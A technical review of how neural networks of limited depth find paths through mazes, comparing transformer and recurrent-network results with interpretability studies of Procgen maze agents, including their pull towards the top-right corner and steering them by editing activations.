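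Positive results can also be hard to apply at a fixed size. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 34 layers are enough for 169 rooms, but they may not all be necessary. Sixteen of them do preparatory work, most of which could be built into the weights of a network for a single maze size. Merrill and Sabharwal also solve their formula for the graph size that a fixed depth can handle, and find that 32 layers are enough for any graph with up to 128 points.

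Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove an exact limit on how far a simplified transformer can trace connections. With L layers and suitable weights, it correctly decides which points are connected in every graph whose connected points are at most 3^L steps apart. Whatever non-negative weights it has, it fails on some graph where two connected points are 3^L + 1 steps apart. The reach triples at each layer because attention multiplies three tables of connections together, whereas path doubling multiplies two. Four layers reach 81 steps, more than a typical path in a full-size maze, and five reach 243, more than the longest possible path.

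An equally exact limit for the IMPALA network would have to cover every method that its particular convolutions, pooling layers and channel widths could carry out, whereas the flood budget applies to only one method.

### What training finds

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested this with small transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Each example gave the transformer a starting point and a goal in a graph with one-way links and no loops. The transformer had to name the next point on a path to the goal, which is much like choosing the mouse's next move.

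They measured an example's difficulty by its lookahead, which is the smaller of the path length and the length of the longest wrong branch from the start. The smaller length matters because a solver can find the right branch either by reaching the goal or by eliminating the alternatives, which is also why dead-end filling helps at a fork.

The results depended heavily on the training examples. Simple random graphs mostly have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a transformer trained on them did poorly at a lookahead of 5, even though some of its training examples were that hard. Saparov and colleagues designed a balanced training set in which all lookaheads were equally common and there were no useful shortcuts. A six-layer transformer learned this set almost perfectly and also did well on the other types of graph.

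They changed parts of the input and of the transformer's attention, and traced which changes affected the answer, to find out how it worked. In most cases the transformer used a form of path merging. For every point in the graph, it stored a set of points reachable from there, and each layer merged sets that overlapped. The sets can double in size at every layer, as in path doubling. But many merges were smaller than they could have been, probably because the transformer had more layers than it needed. A transformer trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but no higher.

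Larger graphs made the method much harder to learn. With eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger transformers did not need noticeably less training to find the solution. Letting the transformer output intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but large graphs remained difficult.

Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for why the training examples matter. They trained two-layer transformers to predict which points are connected in random graphs of 20 points. The transformers made almost no mistakes on new graphs of the same kind, but they almost always failed on two separate chains of ten points each. Two layers are enough for paths of up to 3² = 9 steps, and the ends of each chain are nine steps apart, so the transformers had enough layers for this task. However, they had learned to predict a connection whenever two points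 both had many links.

Ye and colleagues prove that, for the simplified transformer, examples within its reach push training towards the exact method and examples beyond it push training towards the shortcut. Both simplified and ordinary transformers learned the exact method when trained only on graphs within their reach.

Procgen mazes contain a similar mixture. At the start of the episode, 58 per cent of levels are beyond the reach of a one-ended flood. If convolutional networks behave like these transformers, such levels would favour rules of thumb, such as heading for the top-right corner or avoiding shallow dead ends. But the comparison is loose, because the maze agents learn from rewards rather than correct answers, and because even in a large maze, an agent that gets near the cheese sees many pictures in which the remaining path is short.

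Training can also produce methods unlike textbook search algorithms. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes transformers that predict shortest paths by comparing distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the graph's links. A network might therefore find paths through mazes by a method whose steps nobody has counted.

Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments suggest that transformers can use extra depth more easily than extra width. They trained transformers to track a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, a task in which each result depends on the one before. Every 4.8 additional layers doubled the length of the sequence the transformers could track. With depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements to that length. Saparov and colleagues also suggest that transformers that run the same layers repeatedly might learn to search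 more easily.

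## What maze-solving networks of adjustable depth need

Recurrent networks make it possible to measure how many steps path-finding takes in practice. They apply the same layers to a single picture over and over, so researchers can train one on small mazes, run it for longer on larger ones, and see when the answer becomes correct. (This repetition is different from the memory that some game-playing agents have, which carries information from one picture to the next.)

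### Painting the path

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (*Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, 2021) trained networks to find the path through a maze. The input is a picture with black walls, white corridors, and coloured squares for the start and the goal. The network must mark every pixel as on or off the path, and one wrong pixel makes the answer wrong.

The mazes are perfect mazes, and their sizes follow Procgen's convention, so a 9 by 9 maze has five rooms a side in both. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) explains that a depth-first search generates the mazes and that each square is two pixels wide. Depth-first search tends to produce longer corridors and fewer dead ends than Kruskal's algorithm, which Procgen uses, so the paths are probably longer than in Procgen mazes of the same size.

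The recurrent network has one convolution at the start, a block of four convolutions that it repeats, and three convolutions at the end. With n iterations of the block, the picture passes through 4n + 4 layers. There is no pooling, so each convolution moves information one pixel, which is half a maze square. For comparison, the researchers trained feedforward networks with the same number of layers but separate weights for each.

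### Networks of 8 to 44 layers

A related experiment used networks closest in depth to the IMPALA network, which has 15 convolutions. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained networks of 8 to 44 layers on mazes of 9 by 9, 11 by 11 and 13 by 13 squares. They tested each network on new mazes of the size it had trained on. Deeper networks generally did better, and larger mazes were harder at a given depth. Sharing weights between layers made almost no difference.

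With 8 layers, feedforward networks with dilated filters solved 75.6 per cent of 9 by 9 mazes. They solved 90.6 per cent with 12 layers, 93.8 per cent with 16 and 95.0 per cent with 20. Dilated filters have weights spaced further apart, so each convolution reaches further. Networks with ordinary filters did worse.

A larger receptive field could explain part of the gain from depth. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain all of it, because eight ordinary convolutions already cover a 9 by 9 maze and accuracy keeps rising beyond 20 layers. Eight layers are enough for a pixel at the centre of the maze, but the receptive field of a corner pixel reaches the opposite corner only after 17. The argument still holds for the smallest mazes, since 20 is more than 17. The networks with dilated filters also support it. Even with the smallest possible dilation, nine layers would connect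 opposite corners, so the improvement between 12 and 20 layers must come from extra processing.

### From 9 by 9 mazes to much larger ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 9 by 9 mazes and tested them on 13 by 13 mazes. Recurrent networks solved 12.7 per cent of the larger mazes with 20 layers and 29.7 per cent with 44 layers, while feedforward networks solved 7.9 and 22.5 per cent. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations, or 84 layers, solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70 per cent when they ran for five more iterations.

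Running these early networks for much longer made their answers worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues made two changes to prevent this in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022). They fed the picture in again at every iteration, which adds a fifth convolution to the repeated block. They also trained the network to improve its own partial solutions from a random iteration, so that it could not learn behaviour tied to a particular iteration number.

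The new networks trained on 9 by 9 mazes with at most 30 iterations. They then solved 99.9 per cent of 13 by 13 mazes and 97.3 per cent of 59 by 59 mazes. On a set of 100 mazes of 201 by 201 squares, they solved 74 with 2,000 iterations, which amounts to 10,004 layers, and 20 of the failures were wrong by a single pixel. They even solved an 801 by 801 maze. (The text gives 20,000 iterations for this maze and the caption 10,000, but the stated depth of 100,004 layers fits only the larger number.)

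Accuracy on 59 by 59 mazes peaked after 984 iterations on average, but this overstates how many the network needs, because accuracy barely changes over long stretches of iterations. On 13 by 13 mazes, accuracy peaked at iteration 70, while the average maze took 22 iterations to solve. Those 22 iterations are about 115 layers, enough to move information 57 squares. A variant without the repeated input solved 95 per cent of the mazes and took 17 iterations on average, enough to move information about 36 squares.

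Feedforward networks with 124 layers, trained on 9 by 9 mazes, solved 99.9 per cent of new mazes of that size, 38 per cent of 13 by 13 mazes and none of the 59 by 59 ones. They had apparently learned something that worked reliably only at 9 by 9. A lack of depth probably doesn't explain the drop to 38 per cent, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feedforward networks trained on 13 by 13 mazes solve more than 97 per cent of them. At 59 by 59, depth is also a limit, because 124 layers can move information only 62 squares, while the shortest path between opposite corners is at least 116 moves long.

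### What the repeated step does

In February 2023, a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to find out which algorithm such a network learns. The researcher, who published the analysis in 2025, was looking for trained networks that search internally. The researcher took a network of Bansal and colleagues' design, trained on 9 by 9 mazes, and ran it on a single 33 by 33 maze for 40 iterations. After each iteration, the researcher plotted how strongly the network's output favoured "on the path" over "off the path" at every pixel.

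The plots suggested the following method. The network first finds the obvious dead ends, which are open squares with wall on three of their four sides. It marks these squares negative and the start and goal positive. The marks then spread along the corridors, much as in a flood fill. At a junction, the spreading pauses until marks have arrived from all branches but one. The junction becomes positive if any of these marks is positive, and negative otherwise. Its mark then spreads into the remaining branch.

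The process cannot get stuck, because the maze is a tree, with no loops. The researcher later recognised the method as dead-end filling, although the positive marks are an addition. Plain dead-end filling leaves the path open, so a single long corridor needs no rounds. If the network runs until the positive marks meet, it needs at least enough iterations for them to cover the path from both ends.

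The researcher called the task very simple because, in a maze that is a tree, the network only has to find a path, not the shortest one. The network can connect any two points in a maze, which technically makes it a learned optimiser, but the researcher thought its range of goals was too limited for it to be much use in studying more capable learned optimisers.

This was one person's visual inspection of one maze. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues have since compared the output of Bansal and colleagues' network with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes, and found the two identical in 98.8 per cent of cases (*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, 2024).

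In perfect mazes, such agreement is weak evidence of which algorithm the network uses, because every correct method produces the same path. But Knutson and colleagues also included mazes with loops, where dead-end filling wrongly leaves the loops in its answer because every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours. The network left loops in its answers too. This is good evidence that it computes approximately the same function as dead-end filling, although it does not show that its intermediate steps are the same.

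The network no longer matches dead-end filling when the start has more than one opening. Dead-end filling handles these mazes easily, but the network's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent, often because of errors at or next to the start. According to Knutson and colleagues, the start was always at a dead end in the training mazes, although the dataset's description says only that the start and end positions are random. The drop in accuracy was not much greater in larger mazes. With starts at dead ends, the network solved all of the test mazes up to 99 by 99 squares, given 3,000 iterations.

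Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes that included a few loops. These networks were much more accurate overall, but they were worse at extending their method to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched a recognisable algorithm. The earlier networks' simple, repeatable method may therefore depend on training with mazes that all have the same simple structure, as Procgen mazes do.

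Dead-end filling also appears in a very different kind of model. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to assign an "energy" to every way of marking the squares of a 30 by 30 maze, with low energy for good solutions. A search starts with all open squares marked and corrects one random square at a time. Each correction unmarks a dead end, and no maze took more than 290 corrections. This result depends partly on the starting point, because a board with no marks has even lower energy than the correct path.

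Not every repeated network learns to fill dead ends. The path-finding cellular automata that Earle and colleagues trained seemed to work from both ends of the path instead, possibly because their mazes had loops. The short paths suggest scattered walls rather than a perfect maze, and filling dead ends would not be enough to solve a maze with loops.

### Choosing a move

The maze agents have to choose one move rather than mark a whole path. In the worst case, choosing a move takes as many steps as marking the path, but one move is much easier to get right.

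Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) tested both tasks in *NeuralSolver*. For the path task, feedforward networks trained on 9 by 9 mazes solved none of the 59 by 59 mazes they were tested on. For the move task, a feedforward network trained on mazes of up to 13 by 13 squares chose the correct next move 72 per cent of the time on mazes more than 120 squares a side. Judging by its number of parameters, this network had about 120 layers.

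That 72 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Random answers were right about 30 per cent of the time, but guessing among the open neighbours is a better baseline. The average square in a perfect maze has slightly fewer than two open neighbours, so this guess is right more than half the time. Recognising shallow dead ends would improve on it without any long-range search.

Occasional wrong moves can also add up. Esteves and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert in a different game, where the player must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The feedforward network had trained on pictures up to 20 pixels wide. On pictures 128 pixels wide, it chose the expert's action 79 per cent of the time, but when it played the game, its average reward was only 0.07, while the expert's was nearly 1. A maze agent that reliably reaches the cheese in large mazes must therefore do much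 better than 72 per cent at the junctions that matter, or recover well from mistakes.

Esteves and colleagues' own recurrent network chose the correct move every time in the large mazes. Its repeated part has a single convolution, so each iteration moves information one square. In one example, the network's output did not clearly indicate a move until iteration 10, when the internal values near the player's square settled. We would expect this if the answer depends on information that travels through the maze step by step.

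Value iteration networks, which Tamar, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, build this process into the architecture. Every square has a value that estimates how good it is to be there. At each iteration, a convolution uses the values of the neighbouring squares to compute the value of each possible move, and the highest becomes the square's new value. High values spread outwards from the goal by one square per iteration, and the network then picks a move based on the values around the player.

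Tamar and colleagues increased the number of iterations with the size of the grid, using 10 for 8 by 8 grids, 20 for 16 by 16 and 36 for 28 by 28. Their networks reached the goal in 99.6, 99.3 and 97 per cent of cases, while an ordinary network with five convolutions reached it in 97.9, 87.6 and 74.2 per cent. The number of iterations is about 1.3 times the side of the grid. This is enough because the grids have scattered obstacles and allow diagonal moves, so the paths are fairly direct. By the same rule, a 25 by 25 grid would need about 32 iterations, but a maze of that size would need more if the values had to spread along its whole path.

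Procedure cloning, which Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a network to reproduce the intermediate steps of an expert's search, such as the squares that a breadth-first search visits, before it gives the move. Networks trained this way did much better in unfamiliar mazes than networks trained only on the moves. They also perform computation for each step of the search, which a single pass of the IMPALA network cannot do. Extra steps of computation help in other puzzles too, for example when recurrent networks play the box-pushing game Sokoban.

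All of these networks learned from correct answers. A 9 by 9 maze in the path-painting task is a picture of 24 by 24 pixels, so each example provides 576 labels. A Procgen agent gets a reward only when it reaches the cheese, and the training algorithm has to estimate which earlier moves contributed to it. This makes a long-range method harder to learn, even if the network has enough layers for it.

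### What 13 to 15 steps would buy

The table brings the results together. "Trained on 9" means that the network trained only on 9 by 9 mazes.

| Source | Network and task | Side of maze or grid | Layers or iterations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamar and colleagues | feedforward, moves to goal | 28 | 5 convolutions | 74% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | feedforward, dilated filters, path | 9 | 8 layers | 76% |
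| Schwarzschild and colleagues | feedforward, dilated filters, path | 9 | 12 layers | 91% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | feedforward, dilated filters, path | 9 | 16 layers | 94% |
| Tamar and colleagues | value iteration, moves to goal | 8 | 10 iterations | 99.6% |
| Tamar and colleagues | value iteration, moves to goal | 16 | 20 iterations | 99.3% |
| Tamar and colleagues | value iteration, moves to goal | 28 | 36 iterations | 97% |
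| Schwarzschild and colleagues | feedforward, trained on 9, path | 13 | 44 layers | 23% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | recurrent, trained on 9, path | 13 | 44 layers | 30% |
| Bansal and colleagues | feedforward, trained on 9, path | 13 | 124 layers | 38% |
| Bansal and colleagues | recurrent, trained on 9, path | 13 | 22 iterations on average, about 115 layers | 99.9% |
| Bansal and colleagues | recurrent, trained on 9, path | 59 | 984 iterations, about 4,900 layers | 97% |
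| Knutson and colleagues | recurrent, trained on 9, path | 99 | 3,000 iterations, about 15,000 layers | 100% |
| Bansal and colleagues | recurrent, trained on 9, path | 201 | 2,000 iterations, 10,004 layers | 74% |
| Esteves and colleagues | feedforward, next move only | over 120 | about 120 layers | 72% |
| Earle and colleagues | hand-built flood fill | any | one iteration per move of the path | always |

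The IMPALA network's 13 serial steps and 15 convolutions both fall between the rows for 12 and 16 layers. At that depth, a network with dilated filters and no pooling, trained on the correct answers, can mark the whole path in a little over 90 per cent of 9 by 9 mazes. A third of Procgen levels are this size or smaller, and larger mazes are harder at the same depth.

This comparison may underestimate the IMPALA network, because its pooling layers let later convolutions cover a much larger area of the maze. Its flood budget is 22 squares, a distance that would take about 44 ordinary layers in the path-painting networks. But in 13 by 13 mazes, the recurrent networks ran long enough on average for information to travel 36 to 57 squares. The IMPALA network probably could not finish the same procedure in a typical maze of that size, even if its coarse maps preserved every wall.

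The recurrent networks may use more steps than the agent needs, however. They have to rule out every side branch in the maze to produce a correct picture of the solution, while the agent only has to choose a direction at the next junction. Their mazes also probably have longer corridors than Procgen's.

A more direct test would be to train the IMPALA network itself on Procgen mazes, with the correct next move as the label, and measure its accuracy at junctions for each path length. If accuracy stayed high well beyond 41 moves, the network would have to be using a method faster than a flood fill from both ends. A drop near 22 or 41 moves would be consistent with a flood fill, but training might also have failed to find a better method.

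## What trained Procgen agents show

By the end of training, the maze agents reach the cheese in nearly every episode. In mazes of 17 by 17 or larger, which make up 42 per cent of levels, the n = 5 agent starts at least 24 moves from the cheese. A one-way flood covers only about 22 moves, so something else must get the agent through the first part of those mazes.

### How an agent could reach distant cheese

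The network may use a method faster than a flood, such as merging patches. It may also recognise and avoid nearby dead ends, or have learned a general tendency to move towards the top right. Because it chooses a new action at every step, a rough direction may be enough at first, and the network may be able to compute the exact path once the mouse is closer. These explanations can be combined, but each predicts mistakes in different places.

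| Explanation | Where the agent should go wrong |
|---|---|
| Faster method, such as patch merging | mazes whose path keeps crossing the same border between patches |
| Recognising dead ends | forks where the wrong branch is deeper than the network can check |
| Pull to the top right | forks where the correct branch starts by going down or left |
| Fresh decision at every step | early forks, while the cheese is still out of range |

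Choosing afresh at each step cannot repair every early mistake, because the agent has no memory. Suppose the network can recognise a dead end up to 22 moves away, and the mouse enters a wrong branch 40 moves deep. After 18 moves the end comes into range, and the network turns the mouse around. One square back, the end is out of range again, so the network sends the mouse back in. The mouse would go back and forth about 22 squares from the end until it left by chance. Recordings of agents doing this would be good evidence that the network looks only a limited distance ahead. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained on another version of the maze, with a yellow line instead of cheese, occasionally got stuck in a corner. That could be the same behaviour, or it could have a simpler cause.

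### What 500 moves allow

Reaching the cheese within 500 moves is a lenient test, since even an agent that cannot see the maze often passes. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with their view of the game masked to find the trivially achievable score. In the hard setting, which Langosco and colleagues also used, the blind maze agent averaged 4 out of 10 points, so it found the cheese in about 40 per cent of mazes.

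Most of these mazes were probably small. In a maze without loops, a mouse that moves to a random open neighbour at every step needs, on average over both directions between two squares, a number of moves equal to the path length times the number of links between neighbouring open squares. A 5 by 5 maze has 16 links and an average corner-to-corner path of 8.5 moves, so the random mouse takes about 136 moves to make that trip. A full-size maze has 336 links and an average path of 60 to 76 moves, so the same trip takes 20,000 to 25,500 moves. Luck therefore cannot explain reliable success in large mazes.

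However, the trained agents do not have to take the direct route. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward loses 0.1 per cent of its value with each step of delay. The reward of 10 for reaching the cheese is worth 9.4 after 60 moves and 8.9 after 120. An agent that took 120 moves when 60 were enough would therefore lose only about 6 per cent of its reward.

Following one wall would also work surprisingly well. A mouse that did this would go through every link twice before returning to its start. That takes 480 moves in a 21 by 21 maze, so the mouse would find the cheese in time in every maze of that size or smaller, which make up 83 per cent of levels. In a full-size maze the complete tour takes 672 moves, but on average the mouse would reach the top-right corner before the halfway point.

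To follow a wall, an agent without memory would have to see which way the mouse is facing. *Impoola* lists the maze game among those in which the player's image can rotate freely, so the picture may contain this information. But the mouse is only two or three pixels wide, so its direction might be hard to tell. The trained agents also do not behave like wall-followers. Mini and colleagues plotted the n = 5 agent's preferred direction at every square of several mazes and found that the agent usually heads for the cheese when close to it and otherwise follows a path towards the top right.

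The agent's success is more informative if the agent cannot tell which way the mouse is facing. It would then have the same probability of moving outwards from a given corridor square whether the mouse was on its way in or out. The table gives the average number of moves a mouse needs to get out from the end of a side branch, assuming a straight corridor with no forks and ignoring moves that do nothing.

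| Chance of moving outwards | Branch 10 squares deep | Branch 20 squares deep |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38 moves | 88 moves |
| 50% | 100 moves | 400 moves |
| 40% | 630 moves | about 40,000 moves |

Even a slight preference for the wrong direction can therefore use up the whole episode. To succeed nearly every time, the agent has to avoid most deep side branches or tend to move back out of those it enters. A tendency to move towards the top right helps it leave a branch when the way out leads up or right, but takes it further in when the branch ends near the top-right corner. Success in mazes with branches of the second kind would be much better evidence of path-finding than the overall success rate.

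### When the cheese can be anywhere

Langosco and colleagues' chart shows that agents found randomly placed cheese more often when the cheese could appear in a larger region during training. But agents kept using the top-right corner as a substitute goal until that region was quite large.

According to Mini and colleagues, the n = 1 and n = 2 agents never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The n = 5 agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of mazes where it was outside that region and off the path to the corner. In an online discussion with Turner, a commenter predicted that the n = 15 agent would succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. Turner replied with the chart and called this a nice prediction, which suggests that the prediction was correct. He had still found a few recordings in which the n = 15 agent ignored the cheese, and he thought the agent had gone up and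 to the right.

| Region during training | Success with the cheese in a random place |
|---|---|
| 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 | no pursuit of cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares |
| 5 by 5 | 71% of mazes that force a choice between cheese and corner |
| 15 by 15 | apparently above 95% |

An agent that tends to go to the corner can miss the cheese even if it can find a path to it, so the low rates for small regions are not evidence of poor path-finding. The n = 15 agent is more informative. The two largest maze sizes, 23 by 23 and 25 by 25, together make up 17 per cent of levels. If the agent fails in fewer than 5 per cent of all mazes, it must succeed in at least 70 per cent of these largest ones, even if all its failures occur there.

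But cheese placed at random is often close to the mouse. Even in a full-size maze, the average path is then just about within range of a flood from both ends. The agent also benefits from deciding again at every step and having 500 moves. The n = 15 agent's success rate therefore doesn't require a faster method than a flood from both ends, but it does make a one-way flood alone unlikely.

### Path distance and straight-line distance

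Mini and colleagues examined which features of a maze predict whether the n = 5 agent gets the cheese. They used the 5,239 mazes in which the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner at a decision square. They predicted the outcome with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Always predicting that the agent gets the cheese is right 71.4 per cent of the time.

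Used alone, the path distance from the decision square to the cheese raised the accuracy to 75.4 per cent, and the straight-line distance between the same squares raised it to 76.1 per cent. The best single predictor was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right 5 by 5 region, at 77.5 per cent. The agent was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was greater.

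Six distances together reached 84.1 per cent, but the weights of three changed sign between random splits of the data. Mini and colleagues kept the three with stable signs and tested the effect of removing each one.

| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, always predict "cheese" | 71.4% |
| All three stable distances | 82.4% |
| Without path distance, decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
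| Without straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without straight-line distance, cheese to top-right corner | 75.9% |

The effects of path distance and straight-line distance are hard to separate because the two have a correlation of 0.886. Leaving out path distance lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point, or about five mazes in a test set of 1,048. In a second batch of 10,000 runs by the same team, leaving out the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese did not lower accuracy.

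The other agents provide better support for path distance. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for the thirteen agents from n = 3 to n = 15, using about 550 mazes for each. Path distance had a negative weight for all thirteen, while the straight-line distance from the decision square had a negative weight for nine, zero for three and a positive weight for one.

Path distance affects the outcome, but it could do so even if the network doesn't compute the path. An agent that picks its moves at random from a set of probabilities has more chances to go wrong on a longer path. If it has a 5 per cent chance at every junction of taking a wrong turn from which it never recovers, it would reach the cheese 77 per cent of the time with five junctions on the way, and 46 per cent of the time with fifteen.

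Mini and colleagues have one kind of evidence that avoids this problem. They edited mazes to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, and looked at the probabilities of the moves at the decision square. In their published example, a pair of mazes, the agent is far less likely to head for the cheese when the path is longer. This probability comes from a single forward pass, so later mistakes cannot affect it.

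The network must therefore respond to something about the walls that changes with the path's length. This could be the length itself or a simpler cue. Making a path longer means closing one opening and making another, and the new route may begin by leading away from the cheese. A network that tends to choose corridors leading towards the cheese would then react the same way.

No published study seems to plot the agent's success, or the probability of its first move, against path length while holding the straight-line distance fixed. This would require many edited mazes that keep the layout around the decision square the same and place the detours further along the path. A gradual decline as paths get longer would fit diffusion, while a sudden drop would fit a flood with a fixed range.

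If straight-line distance does have a separate influence on the agent, part of the signal from the cheese probably crosses the walls, because a flood that cannot cross walls produces only path distances. Mini and colleagues point out that an optimal agent would generally be influenced only by the number of moves.

A limited range need not come from the difficulty of tracing a path, however. Another researcher placed the n = 5 agent in an empty arena of 15 by 15 squares, where finding a path is easy. The cheese still affected the agent's moves only when it was nearby, and its effect on the later layers became much weaker once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. The network also had the information it needed. A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of activations, explained 98 per cent of the variation in the distance between mouse and cheese, using 10,000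 activations from the layer where Mini and colleagues had found the cheese-tracking channels.

The same experiment is some evidence against a simple pull to the top right. In the middle of the empty arena, with no cheese, the agent had no clear preference for any direction, and it headed for the top-right corner only when near an edge or another corner. The walls may therefore help produce the pull in ordinary mazes. But an empty arena is so unlike the training mazes that both results may fail to carry over to them.

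### Steering the mouse by editing activations

Mini and colleagues could also send the mouse to a chosen place by changing the activations in the cheese-tracking channels. They removed the cheese, raised a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and measured how likely the agent was to go straight to the corresponding square. They used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path, which does not automatically fall as the path gets longer.

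In 13 by 13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647. Raising an activation in all eleven cheese-tracking channels increased it to 0.695, and placing real cheese on the square increased it more. A mouse choosing at random between the two directions of a corridor would score 0.5. The agent does better than that, but with a probability of 0.695 at each move, it would complete 24 moves in a row without a mistake only about once in 6,000 attempts.

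The edits also test the flood more strictly, because they enter halfway through the network. The edited layer comes after the first residual block of block 2, which leaves only six serial steps. The first two cover 4 pixels each and the last four cover 8 each, for a total of 40 pixels, or 15.6 grid squares. A flood that starts from the edited activation can cover a path of at most about 16 moves. If a second flood has been spreading from the mouse since the first layer, the two together can cover about 35 moves.

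If an edit reliably changed the choice at a fork more than 35 moves from its target, neither kind of flood could explain it. The results for 13 by 13 mazes do not show whether this happens, because many squares in those mazes are within 16 moves of the start and most are probably within 35. The measure also averages over the whole path, including the last moves, when the target is close.

Steering worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the path between the bottom-left and top-right corners. A flood with a limited range would produce both effects, but so would a fixed tendency to move toward the top right. Suppose an agent with this tendency makes the correct move with probability 0.9 on its usual path and 0.5 after leaving it. If the target is 20 moves along the usual path and then 5 moves into a side branch, the geometric mean of the move probabilities is 0.80. If the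 target is 20 moves into the branch instead, the mean falls to 0.67, even though the probabilities on and off the path are unchanged.

Mini and colleagues partly corrected for this by dividing each result by the probability for the same square without the edit. The edit increased the probability at every distance from the usual path, so its influence does not stop completely at some fixed range. But the averages mix mazes of different sizes and forks at different distances from the target, so they could hide a sudden drop at individual forks.

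In another test, the team replaced the activations in the eleven channels with those from other mazes. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The later layers therefore combine the location of the cheese with information about the walls to choose a branch. They could do this by tracing the path, but in many mazes choosing the branch that leads roughly towards the cheese would be enough.

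### Shallower networks and sharper pictures

If maze-solving depended on a long chain of steps, a much shallower network should do worse. A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained one with five convolutions instead of fifteen on Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects up to three keys, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. The agent's average reward was 9.99, which means it succeeded in 99.9 per cent of episodes if the gem is worth 10, as the cheese is. Heist is hard to win by luck, since the blind agents of Cobbe and colleagues scored only 2 in the hard setting and 3.5 in the easy one.

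Five convolutions allow at most five serial steps before the dense layers. Even if each moved a flood 8 pixels, the longest distance per step in the IMPALA network, they would cover only 40 pixels, or about 16 squares of a 25 by 25 grid, so success in Heist does not require a long flood. But the Heist mazes are probably smaller than the largest ones in Maze, and the agent does not have to see the whole route at once. It can head for the next key, then the next lock, and make new decisions on the way.

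In the student's measurements of the shallow network, several channels had strongly negative values along the parts of the maze that the player still had to visit, and these values moved towards zero as the player collected each object. Setting the values in a region to zero made the agent avoid that region, although the corridors stayed open. The network therefore appears to mark corridors as worth visiting, which resembles the result of a search, but we cannot tell from the marks how many steps it took to compute them.

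The small network learned a successful policy only when trained on unlimited new levels, not on the usual 200 to 500 fixed ones. The full IMPALA network can learn Heist from a limited set, so extra layers may make the game easier to learn even if the learned method does not need them.

The network in *Impoola* averages each channel over all positions before the dense layer, so the dense layer does not receive a map of the maze. If this network solves large mazes, its convolutions must work out the direction. A flood with direction labels would still work, because the channel active at the cheese gives the direction, and averaging keeps the channels separate. *Impoola* reports the largest gains in games where the view does not follow the player, and Maze is one of these games. However, its results for single games are learning curves that combine mazes of every size, so they do not show performance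 on large mazes separately.

*Impoola* tested a fourth block of convolutions as an alternative to average pooling, but the block would be more useful as a test of depth. Four more residual convolutions at a spacing of 16 pixels would let a flood spread about 47 squares instead of 22, provided that each position could summarise a patch about six squares wide. If the flood's reach limits the agents, they should improve most in mazes with paths between 22 and 47 moves long.

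Changing the size of the picture allows a similar test without changing the convolutions. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) built a version of Procgen that shows the same levels at different resolutions, and trained agents on pictures from 48 to 112 pixels wide. They give the receptive field as 141 pixels, which matches the calculation for this network. That is about 220 per cent of the picture's width at 64 pixels and 125 per cent at 112.

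The distance a flood can spread is also fixed in pixels. The 13 serial steps cover 57 pixels, so a flood can cross fewer grid squares in a higher-resolution image.

| Width of picture, pixels | Pixels per grid square | Flood budget, grid squares | Width of a final patch, grid squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.92 | 29.7 | 4.2 |
| 64 | 2.56 | 22.3 | 3.1 |
| 80 | 3.20 | 17.8 | 2.5 |
| 96 | 3.84 | 14.8 | 2.1 |
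| 112 | 4.48 | 12.7 | 1.8 |

These are calculated values for the 25 by 25 grid. Going from 64 to 112 pixels cuts the budget almost in half, so an agent that relied on a flood should find long paths harder at the higher resolution. But the higher resolution also makes the final patches smaller and the walls easier to see, which should make the flood easier to learn. The two effects could cancel out in an average over all maze sizes, but it should be possible to tell them apart in large mazes with long paths.

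Trumpp and colleagues found that higher-resolution images reliably helped both the IMPALA network and *Impoola* in the hard setting. With each network at its best resolution and width, *Impoola* scored 28 per cent higher than IMPALA. The gains were largest in games where the player has to see small or distant objects precisely. These figures cover all 16 games, so we can't tell from them whether the shorter flood budget hurts performance in Maze. Testing that would require Maze scores broken down by path length at each resolution. If agents did equally well on long paths at 64 and 112 pixels, a flood would be an unlikely explanation for their success.
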